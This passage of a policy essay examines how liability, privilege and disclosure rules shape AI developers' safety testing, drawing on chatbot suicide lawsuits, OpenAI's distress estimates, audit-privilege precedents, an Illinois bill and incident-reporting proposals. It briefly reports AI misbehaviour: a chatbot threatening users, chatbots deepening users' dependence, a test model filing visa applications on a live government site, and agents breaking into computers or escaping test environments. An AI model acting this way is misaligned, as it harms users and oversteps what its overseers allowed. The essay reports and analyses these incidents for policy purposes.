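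The number of published cases, like the number of reports of child abuse material, depends on how hard a company looks and what it decides to count. A developer that has published none may have better-behaved agents or worse monitoring. Casper and colleagues give an older example of what voluntary disclosure leaves out. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot became aggressive and threatened users in 2023.

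### The missing audits in New York City

Employers can decide for themselves whether New York City's Local Law 144 applies to them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, and must post a summary of the results online. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 30% of men and 18% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 18 / 30, or 0.6. The employer must publish this ratio but does not have to improve it.

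For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits. The students found that 18 employers, fewer than 5%, had posted one. Only 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool.

The other 373 employers, which posted no audit, may still have complied with the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer can decide that its recruiters' opinions count slightly more than the score and consider the tool exempt, and no outsider can check. An employer without a posted audit may therefore have no such tool, may have one that it considers exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty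 "null compliance".

An employer has good reason to choose the exemption. American discrimination law often treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so publishing a ratio of 0.6 would help rejected applicants sue. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation, although violations can accumulate daily. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not cover it. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts the same pattern when disclosure is voluntary.

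New York City did little to check whether companies complied with the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

Developers of advanced AI models cannot avoid coverage as easily. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the European code expected it to cover only 5 to 15 companies, and coverage depends mainly on how much computing power a model took to train, which is harder to dispute than the weight a recruiter gives to a score. The AI Office will notice if one of these companies files no report, but it may find it harder to notice when a report omits a subject. If a developer's public summary does not mention emotional dependence, a reader cannot tell whether the company tested for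 it and found nothing, decided that it was not a systemic risk, or never considered it.

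## Chatbot lawsuits and the records AI companies keep

AI laws in Europe and the United States require few tests for emotional dependence or suicide risk. Families who blame a chatbot for a death have therefore sued under ordinary product liability and negligence law. Section 230 may not shield a company from liability for text its own model generates. These lawsuits can force companies to hand over test results and chat logs that no regulator has asked to see.

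### How *Garcia* opened the way and then ended

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed an intense emotional bond with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters. That October, Garcia sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) lists claims of negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, in which Garcia blamed the chatbot's humanlike design and lack of safeguards.

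In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. Character Technologies had argued that free speech law protected the chatbot's words, but the judge would not accept this at that early stage. She allowed claims about defects in the app itself rather than the ideas it expressed. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, whether the chatbot was legally a "product" remained an open question.

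The companies could now expect discovery. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that even defendants who win such cases may first face broad demands for internal test records and risk assessments.

No jury saw any such records from Character Technologies, because the company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the lawsuit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The agreement in principle covered several lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The Florida court never decided whether the design was defective or what the company had known about users in distress.

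### What OpenAI's classifiers flagged

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their amended complaint, Edelson PC's *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, relies heavily on scores from classifiers, programs that rate each message for categories such as violence and self-harm.

The parents allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that their son was 16. Yet the system never ended a conversation, and it gave a self-harm score of 0% to his last photograph, which showed preparations for his suicide.

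These numbers may not come from OpenAI's files. The parents included them in their first complaint, before discovery could have begun, and they had found the conversations on their son's devices. OpenAI offers its moderation classifier to outside developers, so the family's lawyers could have run the conversations through it themselves. If they did, the scores show what OpenAI's software could detect, and the family would need discovery to establish what the company recorded at the time.

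Stored scores would be dated evidence that OpenAI had a warning, although it could reply that no employee had read them. If OpenAI stored nothing, the parents could still argue that it had constructive knowledge of the danger, meaning that it should have known, because it owned a tool that would have detected it.

Edelson PC also points out that ChatGPT automatically refused requests for copyrighted books and song lyrics but kept talking about suicide. The contrast fits the theory that companies build their strictest controls around the harms most likely to get them sued, although blocking song lyrics is also much easier than judging how a desperate person will react when a chatbot refuses to talk.

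OpenAI used the same conversations in its November 2025 response to the lawsuit. Its lawyers counted more than 100 times ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and people he trusted, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that OpenAI accused the family of quoting selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming Raine for breaking its terms of use.

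Both counts could be accurate. The logs help the parents show that OpenAI had warnings, but OpenAI also needs the logs to show how often ChatGPT recommended help.

A detector can still increase a company's liability while making users safer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 users a year would be seriously harmed without a detector and 5% of them would win a lawsuit, so the company would lose five cases. A detector with a good response might prevent 60 of those injuries, but if its timestamped warnings let 30% of the remaining 40 victims win, the company would lose 12 cases. It could reduce its losses by responding better to the warnings or by not having a detector.

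### A week of testing before release

The parents also criticise OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, the model their son used. Citing press reports, they allege that OpenAI moved the launch to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They say that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful responses from a model.

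The parents' evidence about the type of test is easier to check. They infer from the system card for OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, published in August 2025, that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o mostly with single harmful questions. GPT-4o had a perfect score for self-harm instructions on that kind of test, but scored 73.5% on a newer test with several rounds of conversation. OpenAI had also made the newer test harder in other ways, so the length of the conversations may not explain the whole drop, and the 26.5% failure rate on that test is not the rate in ordinary use.

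A model can get a perfect score on a test of single prompts and still be dangerous to heavy users. If a model fails once in every 1,000 risky messages, and each failure is independent, it has an 82% chance of passing a test of 200 prompts without an error. But a user who sent 377 such messages would have about a 31% chance of getting at least one dangerous reply. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer.

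OpenAI had published the 73.5% score nearly three weeks before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit did not prompt the test. The parents also quote successive versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, and allege that the May 2024 version dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. OpenAI published more comparisons with GPT-4o in October, after the lawsuit was filed, though a cautious lawyer might conclude from the case that it should publish less and stop running new tests on old models.

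The amended complaint accuses OpenAI of "intentional misconduct", while the original alleged "reckless indifference" (eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*). The change makes internal messages more important because the parents would have to prove what executives actually knew.

Other plaintiffs make similar claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o collected intimate data about a user's worsening mental state and used it to keep him talking. In February 2026 a California judge combined *Raine* with 11 other cases for joint management and paused them until a new judge could take over (San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). OpenAI supported combining the cases, and the Raines opposed it. The lawyers who requested it expected discovery to involve terabytes of data. Joint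 discovery could let plaintiffs in all 12 cases use the same damaging document.

According to Mondaq, the court has not yet decided whether OpenAI owed Adam Raine a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused his death. Lawyers filed four more suits in October 2026 and expected them to join the group. A federal case over a man who killed his mother and himself is proceeding alongside the state cases (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

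### More than a million users a week

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of severe distress. The estimates were percentages of weekly users, a group OpenAI had put at 800 million earlier that month.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
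| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in several rows, so the numbers cannot be added. OpenAI worked with mental health clinicians to define the problems, then estimated how often they appeared in real conversations. It warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in method can change the estimates considerably.

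Among a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. A classifier that found all of them and wrongly flagged just 0.2% of everyone else would add almost 2,000 false cases, more than doubling the count. A classifier could also miss people who hint at suicide without mentioning it.

The figures do not show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse. More than 1% of American adults make a suicide plan each year, so a service with 800 million users would have many such users even if it harmed nobody. OpenAI could measure ChatGPT's effect by randomly giving similar users different versions of the model and comparing how they fared. The October estimates also covered a single period, so they could not show whether the problem was growing.

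Altman had given a different number in a September interview, estimating that about 1,500 people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. *One pager on amended complaint*, a summary of the Raines' case, calls this estimate an admission. But Altman had taken a figure of about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that 10% of the people who died used ChatGPT, a calculation he could have made without looking at any user's conversations.

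The timing suggests that lawsuits influenced the October publication. It came two months after the Raines sued and days after they amended their complaint. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI had already announced parental controls after the suit. Dupré (2026) notes in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* that Character.AI also introduced parental controls after litigation.

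OpenAI began studying its users' emotional well-being before the Raines sued. In March 2025 it published research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on emotional use of ChatGPT, including a four-week experiment with almost 1,000 people. On 4 August, three weeks before the lawsuit, the company said it was developing better tools to detect distress because GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or dependency.

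In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they measured their chatbots' effects on children. In October California passed a law that will require companies offering companion chatbots to report, starting in July 2027, how often they refer users to crisis services.

The lawsuit therefore probably affected when OpenAI published its estimates more than whether it studied distress. Publishing them also helped OpenAI commercially, because it presented the figures alongside an updated model that it said handled these conversations better.

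The estimates will make it hard for OpenAI to argue that harm to suicidal users after October 2025 was unforeseeable, but they are weaker evidence of what it knew when Adam Raine died. In a negligence case, knowing that many users are at risk can be enough to require precautions, even if the company cannot name those users. Copyright's safe harbour turned on more specific knowledge, and YouTube's general estimates were not enough to show that it knew about particular clips.

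### Threats that the company had already flagged

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence in June 2025 but had not told the police. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, describes the lawsuit the province filed in September. The province, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them.

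British Columbia argues that "one telephone call" could have prevented the killings (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says its reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for involving the police (EconoTimes, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). If the case reaches discovery, the province can request that history and any notes explaining why OpenAI did not call the police.

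In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The first argument is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case because OpenAI had flagged the account, so the second may matter more there.

American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. California's Supreme Court made an exception in *Tarasoff* (1976) for therapists whose patients pose a serious danger to others. Courts have not settled whether chatbot companies have a similar duty. If courts imposed that duty only on companies that had reviewed a threat, a company could avoid it by not reviewing threats. Courts could remove that incentive by requiring companies to detect the threats a reasonable developer would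 have found, but they would then have to decide how closely companies should monitor private conversations.

Warning the police more often also has drawbacks. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 alarming accounts a month, and five belong to people planning violence. Reporting all 1,000 would expose 995 harmless people to a police inquiry, including novelists and people only venting their anger. Reporting the 50 most alarming might catch three of the five, but the company would then have a record of deciding not to report the other two. A company concerned only with liability might report far too many people or stop reviewing accounts.

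To protect users' privacy, OpenAI treated self-harm differently and declined to refer such cases to the police (Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*).

A warning can also come from a potential victim. In April 2026 a woman who feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence sued OpenAI. Her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to someone the giver knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. OpenAI said it had suspended his account when it first learned of the situation, a day before she sued. Her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. A judge soon ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to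 Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). A company may therefore have to disclose logs within days of being sued.

### How a test becomes evidence

The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI developers if the courts consider AI socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to prove that a developer was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks negligence law can still lead to better testing, as it has in computer security.

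Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test how its chatbot responds to delusions in long conversations.

| What the developer does | A plaintiff's argument | The developer's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Runs no test | A careful company would have tested and found the danger | The industry did not yet expect this test |
| Finds a serious problem and releases the model unchanged | The company foresaw the harm | The benefits outweighed the risk |
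| Finds a problem and fixes most of it | The company knew that some danger remained | It took reasonable care |
| Runs a weak test and finds nothing | The company chose a test it expected to pass | It looked for the danger in good faith |

The Raines make several of these arguments at once. They allege that OpenAI's testing was rushed and inadequate, and that OpenAI learned of the weakness either during testing or in the months after release. Both claims can be true, because a company can test poorly before release and learn of a weakness from its users afterwards.

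An expert can run a test the developer never ran, even years later, if the developer has kept the model, just as an expert can analyze a video app's old logs. The plaintiff must still prove that a reasonable developer would have run the test at the time, which is hard while standards are changing quickly.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care its developer took. Their approach could make a good detector more useful to the defence, but a detector whose warnings the company ignored would still help the plaintiff.

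State governments have also begun to sue over testing. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The attorneys general cite OpenAI's public admissions about the Hugging Face break-in as evidence against it, and Iowa has added a separate claim over how the company tests autonomous agents. Axios reports that more than a dozen attorneys general have also asked the company to preserve documents about the break-in.

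### Testing through lawyers

A developer could try to keep a bad test result out of discovery by having lawyers direct the test. Some American law firms sell red teaming of AI models and advertise privilege as one of its advantages. Companies received similar advice after the March 2026 verdicts against Meta. There is much less evidence about how often AI developers follow such advice than about lawyers' control of data-breach reports.

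Suppose a developer's lawyers hire outside testers, who find that a chatbot encourages delusions in 12% of long test conversations. Engineers retrain the model, and the rate falls to 2% in a second test. Privilege would probably cover the lawyers' memo on legal risk and any messages the testers wrote to help the lawyers give advice. As in *Upjohn*, a plaintiff could still question the engineers about the underlying facts, or ask an expert to repeat the test.

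It is harder to tell whether the testers' report is privileged. An AI developer would struggle to protect routine pre-release tests, as Capital One did with its breach report, because the developer needs the tests to improve the model and catastrophic-risk laws require some of them. California courts consider the dominant purpose of the lawyer-client relationship, so the results of an engineering project may not be privileged if the lawyer's main role is to manage it. The developer would have a stronger claim to privilege for a special investigation that its lawyers ordered after a death.

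Secrecy also has a disadvantage in court. If the developer wanted to tell the jury that retraining had reduced the rate to 2%, it would probably have to disclose the earlier 12% as well. A developer that expects to need its tests to prove reasonable care therefore has a reason not to make them privileged.

Outside researchers would lose more. A company usually gives up privilege when it shares a document with outsiders, so its lawyers would advise against giving the report to academics or other developers. The report might contain the prompts that triggered the delusions, the failure rate for each version of the model, and fixes that did not work. Researchers could test the released chatbot themselves, but not the versions the developer had discarded. A competitor whose model had the same fault would have to find the fault independently.

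If privileged testing became common, published results would probably become less representative. A developer could test privately, fix what it found and then publish only the better results of a second test. Readers of the system card would not know about the first test. OpenAI published its distress estimates during the Raine lawsuit, which is some evidence against this prediction.

Privilege over OpenAI's tests would not stop plaintiffs from studying users' conversations with ChatGPT. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised chats to news publishers that were suing it for copyright infringement. If the judge in the California cases ordered something similar, the families' experts could use the chats to estimate how often ChatGPT gives suicidal users a dangerous answer.

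## Rules that reward companies for looking

Lawmakers can encourage companies to study the harm their products do by reducing what they stand to lose in court from that research, or by making them pay more if they don't do it. Most proposals take the first approach, which companies prefer.

### Protecting the study or raising the cost of ignorance

In a hypothetical example from the economic analysis, victims could prove 5% of their cases without the firm's study and 60% with it. Not studying cost the firm an average of $1 million, while studying cost $4.2 million, so the firm did no study.

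Suppose the law makes the study privileged, so that victims win 5% of the time whether or not the firm does it. For the firm, this is the same as doing the study and keeping no record of it. Studying costs the firm 2, which is still more than not studying, and the firm would not fit the safeguard even after a bad result.

A stronger protection would give immunity to any firm that does the study and fits the safeguard if the result is bad. The firm would then pay only for the study and any safeguard, at an expected cost of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3. This is still three times the cost of not doing the study.

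Courts could instead presume causation against a firm that did no study, so that victims win 60% of the time even without one. Not studying would then cost the firm 11.2, compared with 4.2 for studying, so it would study. The EU's presumptions don't go this far, since none penalises a company for skipping an optional test. Without such a presumption, not studying costs the firm only 1, so a fine for not studying would also work if it averaged more than 3.2.

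| Rule | Cost of ignorance | Cost of studying | Does the firm study? | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 4.2 | No | 20 |
| Privilege for the study | 1 | 2 | No | 20 |
| Immunity for firms that study and fit the safeguard | 1 | 3 | No | 20 |
| Presumption against firms that did no study | 11.2 | 4.2 | Yes | 5 |
| Fine averaging 4 for not studying | 5 | 4.2 | Yes | 5 |

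Protection leads to little testing here because a firm that doesn't test faces so little liability. It would matter more if victims had some evidence of their own. Without protection, the firm chooses to study once victims can prove 21% of their cases without its help. Immunity lowers that threshold to 15%, since 0.15 × 20 = 3, and privilege lowers it to about 17%. (If victims win a share p of cases, ignorance costs the firm 20p and studying under privilege costs it 3 + 2p, which is less once p passes one sixth.) Protection therefore changes the decision only within a fairly narrow range. Above 21%, the firm would have studied anyway, and immunity just increases victims' uncompensated harm from 0.8 to 2.

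Combining the two approaches can raise society's cost without making the product safer. If the firm's study is privileged and the average fine for not studying is 1.5, not studying costs the firm 2.5 and studying costs it 2. So the firm does the study, keeps a bad result private and leaves the product unchanged. Society's cost rises to 21 because it now includes a useless study.

*When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution* (Dana, 2010) gives an example in which protection looks better, involving products that contain engineered particles too small to see. Testing a product already on the market would cost the company almost nothing and would certainly reveal any harm. If the test found harm, the company would withdraw the product and owe $3 million to people already hurt. If it kept selling without testing, its liability could reach $400 million, but there is only a 0.7% chance that anyone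 else would trace the harm, so it expects to pay $2.8 million, or $200,000 less. A discount of about 7% on the $3 million would make testing the less expensive choice, and the public would gain far more than the amount of the discount.

Dana proposed liability relief for companies that test before and after release, with several conditions. Companies could still be sued over how they responded to a danger they actually knew about. Regulators would supervise the tests, the public could see the main results, and every company would carry insurance so that injured people could still be paid. He expected the first companies to be hard to recruit and suggested extra rewards for them. He pointed out that public research makes ignorance riskier for a company because it raises the chance that someone else will find the harm.

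### Lenders that test themselves for discrimination

In 1996, Congress amended two laws against discrimination in lending to create a conditional privilege for banks that test themselves. A bank can send pairs of testers, one Black and one white, to describe similar finances and ask about a mortgage. If the staff treat them differently, the bank has produced the evidence that a rejected applicant needs for a lawsuit. The privilege lets the bank withhold the results from applicants and regulators, but if the test shows a likely violation, the bank must correct it or lose the protection.

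That condition removes the main flaw of an ordinary privilege. After a bad result, the firm in the example would fit the safeguard, because it would expect to pay 10.5 if it did and 60 if it didn't. But studying would cost 1 + 0.2 × 10.5 = 3.1, so the firm would still prefer not to study.

The regulations limit the privilege to tests that create new information. A bank that analyses its existing loan files by race gets no protection, even though this often costs less than running a new test. A bank that runs a qualifying test loses the privilege if it uses a good result to defend itself. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer's simulated conversations with a chatbot but not its analysis of stored chats, which may contain better evidence about emotional dependence.

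Nobody seems to have measured whether lenders tested more after 1996. Lenders are also an imperfect example, because not looking for disparities was never very safe for them. Federal law requires most mortgage lenders to report applicants' race and whether each application succeeded, so regulators and journalists can look for disparities themselves.

### Environmental audits

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed secrecy for environmental audits and offered companies lower fines instead. Under a policy it adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000, a company can avoid the part of a fine that reflects the violation's seriousness if it finds the violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. The EPA can still take back whatever the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and those the company was already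 required to monitor for. It doesn't protect companies from private lawsuits.

Many states went further. Oregon made environmental audits privileged in 1993, and more than 20 states later adopted a similar privilege, immunity from fines for violations that companies disclosed, or both.

Researchers have studied these programmes more closely than the lending privilege. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed under the federal policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were usually minor, and more of them concerned reporting than emissions. Companies may have kept quiet about serious pollution, or their audits may have been better at finding missing forms than serious pollution. Either way, the policy achieved less than the number of disclosures suggests.

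In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel combined disclosures under the policy with records of enforcement. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Immunity and the fear that an inspector will find the violation first therefore both seem to encourage disclosure. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of companies that audited themselves gave that fear as one of their reasons for doing so.

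A plant can disclose more without looking harder, by reporting leaks it already knew about. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturing plants in the late 1990s and found that state audit laws had no noticeable effect on how much the plants audited. The survey relied on managers' own accounts, but the result fits the worked example, in which protection alone does not change the firm's decision.

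Findings also differ on whether participating facilities become cleaner. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) studied compliance with hazardous waste rules among manufacturers in Michigan, a state with both privilege and immunity, and found no significant effect of audits on long-term compliance. Audits were not randomly assigned in either study, and managers who volunteer violations may already have decided to run their plants better.

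### Confidential reports in hospitals

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports of errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, which analyses them and advises the hospital. The law makes these reports privileged and confidential. It does not protect the patient's medical chart or other original records, so an injured patient can still obtain the basic facts. An AI law could similarly protect a developer's analysis of an incident while leaving the underlying logs open to discovery.

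The inspector general of the US health department surveyed hospitals about the system in 2019. More than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and about 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent later incidents. These results are encouraging, but the hospitals were judging a programme they had chosen to join, and nobody counted the incidents.

Reviewers for an earlier study by the same office searched the records of a sample of Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008, identified those harmed by their care, and checked whether the hospitals' incident systems had recorded the harm. The systems had captured only 14% of the harmful events. For 62% of the events, staff had not thought the harm was something to report.

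The 2005 Act's organisations were only starting up at the time, so the result does not measure their effect. It suggests, though, that legal protection would have solved only part of the problem. A nurse who regards a bedsore as a normal part of a long stay will not report it, even on a confidential form. Engineers could similarly regard an agent's odd behaviour as an ordinary bug and not report it.

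### Shields for developers that publish safety reports

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, was the clearest American attempt to offer AI developers protection from liability in exchange for safety work. A developer would qualify if it published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a summary of its test results when it released the model. It would then not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defines critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through either a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

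OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that this approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The company also hoped that state laws would lead to a national framework. There is a reasonable case for some such exchange, because a developer that publishes a bad test result helps future plaintiffs, and a shield could compensate it for that.

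Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Law professor Anat Lior told Munis that the law does not usually consider the company's state of mind for highly dangerous activities. Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, objected that developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement.

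The bill's text supports Weil's criticism. It prescribes no particular test and lets the developer redact its reports to protect trade secrets. It also requires no reports if the developer does not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated. A developer that has barely examined the new model will find it easier to expect no difference.

The exception for recklessness also favours developers that know less about their models' dangers, as Hawley's recklessness standard for AI agents would. A developer that asks its model ten easy questions about pathogens can say it did not know of a danger that a month of testing with biologists would have revealed. The shield protects a developer that tests thoroughly only if it then fixes what it finds, while a developer that tests superficially gets the same protection for much less money.

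One better-designed clause also lets a developer with a similar protocol of its own qualify if it agrees that a federal agency may examine and evaluate its models, and that the government may release information about evaluations of models already on the market. An agency that runs its own tests can expose a superficial report. But the developer could choose an easier way to qualify, and the bill has nothing like the insurance in Dana's proposal, so the victims of a careless developer might receive no compensation.

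The shield would also do little for the harms people have blamed on chatbots so far. It does not cover the death of one person, so a developer that studied suicide risk would gain no protection from it. A developer could be liable for carelessness that killed 99 people but immune if the same carelessness killed 100.

As of April 2026, the bill had not moved since it was sent to a subcommittee in February, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). In July, Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315. It requires leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and have independent auditors check every year that they follow them, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). OpenAI endorsed this law too, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency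 and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But because the auditors check each company against its own standards, the law gives companies the same reason to keep their frameworks vague as California's does.

### Letting outsiders test the models

Outside researchers can also find problems that a company has not looked for, but they may have to break its terms of service to do so. To test whether a chatbot will help write malware, a researcher has to ask it to, and the developer may close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies of seven AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for this work. Most protections covered only traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher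 had acted in good faith.

Klyman and colleagues propose two safe harbours that would protect researchers rather than developers. The legal safe harbour would be a promise by companies not to sue over good-faith research. This matters in the United States because companies can invoke laws against hacking and against bypassing copyright controls. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company argued that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. The technical safe harbour would protect vetted researchers from losing their accounts. Klyman and colleagues want lawmakers to require these protections if companies do not offer them voluntarily.

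The main objection is that a criminal trying to get bomb-making instructions can claim to be doing research. Klyman and colleagues answer that the protection would cover only people who obey the law and the company's rules for disclosing flaws, and that someone outside the company could help vet applicants. Vetting would take time and still miss some people. Even so, OpenAI extended its protections to some model safety research after seeing an early draft of the group's work, and Anthropic began paying people who found ways to defeat its safeguards against the most dangerous requests.

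A safe harbour for outside research makes ignorance riskier for the firm. If such research let victims in the worked example prove 25% of their cases without the firm's study, ignorance would cost the firm 0.25 × 20 = 5, and it would choose to study. The effect would be strongest for dangers that anyone can reproduce by typing a prompt. A safe harbour would do less to expose emotional dependence unless researchers also got access to the company's data, because outsiders cannot otherwise see how millions of conversations affected the people who had them.

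### Confidential incident reports

A developer that discovers its agent has broken into someone else's computer has to decide whom to tell, and governments have been changing what they offer developers that report. Companies still decide how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. President Trump's AI task force responded by declaring that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and then put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

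A month later the task force took a softer approach, urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent. Officials thought that existing enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing information. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes the resulting December memo as covering cyber threat reports from companies in general. If so, the memo may not cover reports of a model that misbehaves without attacking anyone.

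The promise is also weak because federal agencies cannot stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. Eight state attorneys general have already used OpenAI's public admissions about the Hugging Face break-in against it. After 12 months, the government and the company would still have the reports, and a cautious lawyer would ask what happens to them then. An older law on sharing information about cyberattacks was also due to expire in December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

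GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends testing safe harbours for candid early reports as one of seven changes. The others include covering near misses and incidents during training, specifying which data developers must preserve, and requiring independent investigations of serious cases. This combination is more promising than confidentiality alone, because a rule to preserve data stops a company from reporting a sanitised version and deleting the rest, and an explicit duty to report near misses would address the confusion found in the hospital study.

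Trout and colleagues would require companies to disclose severe incidents, while a voluntary database at the government's standards institute would collect anonymous reports of other problems. They model the database on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names from pilots' reports, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. But that system protects individual pilots, and there are many of them. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, so even with the names removed, a report of an agent escaping a test environment might let anyone in the field identify the developer.

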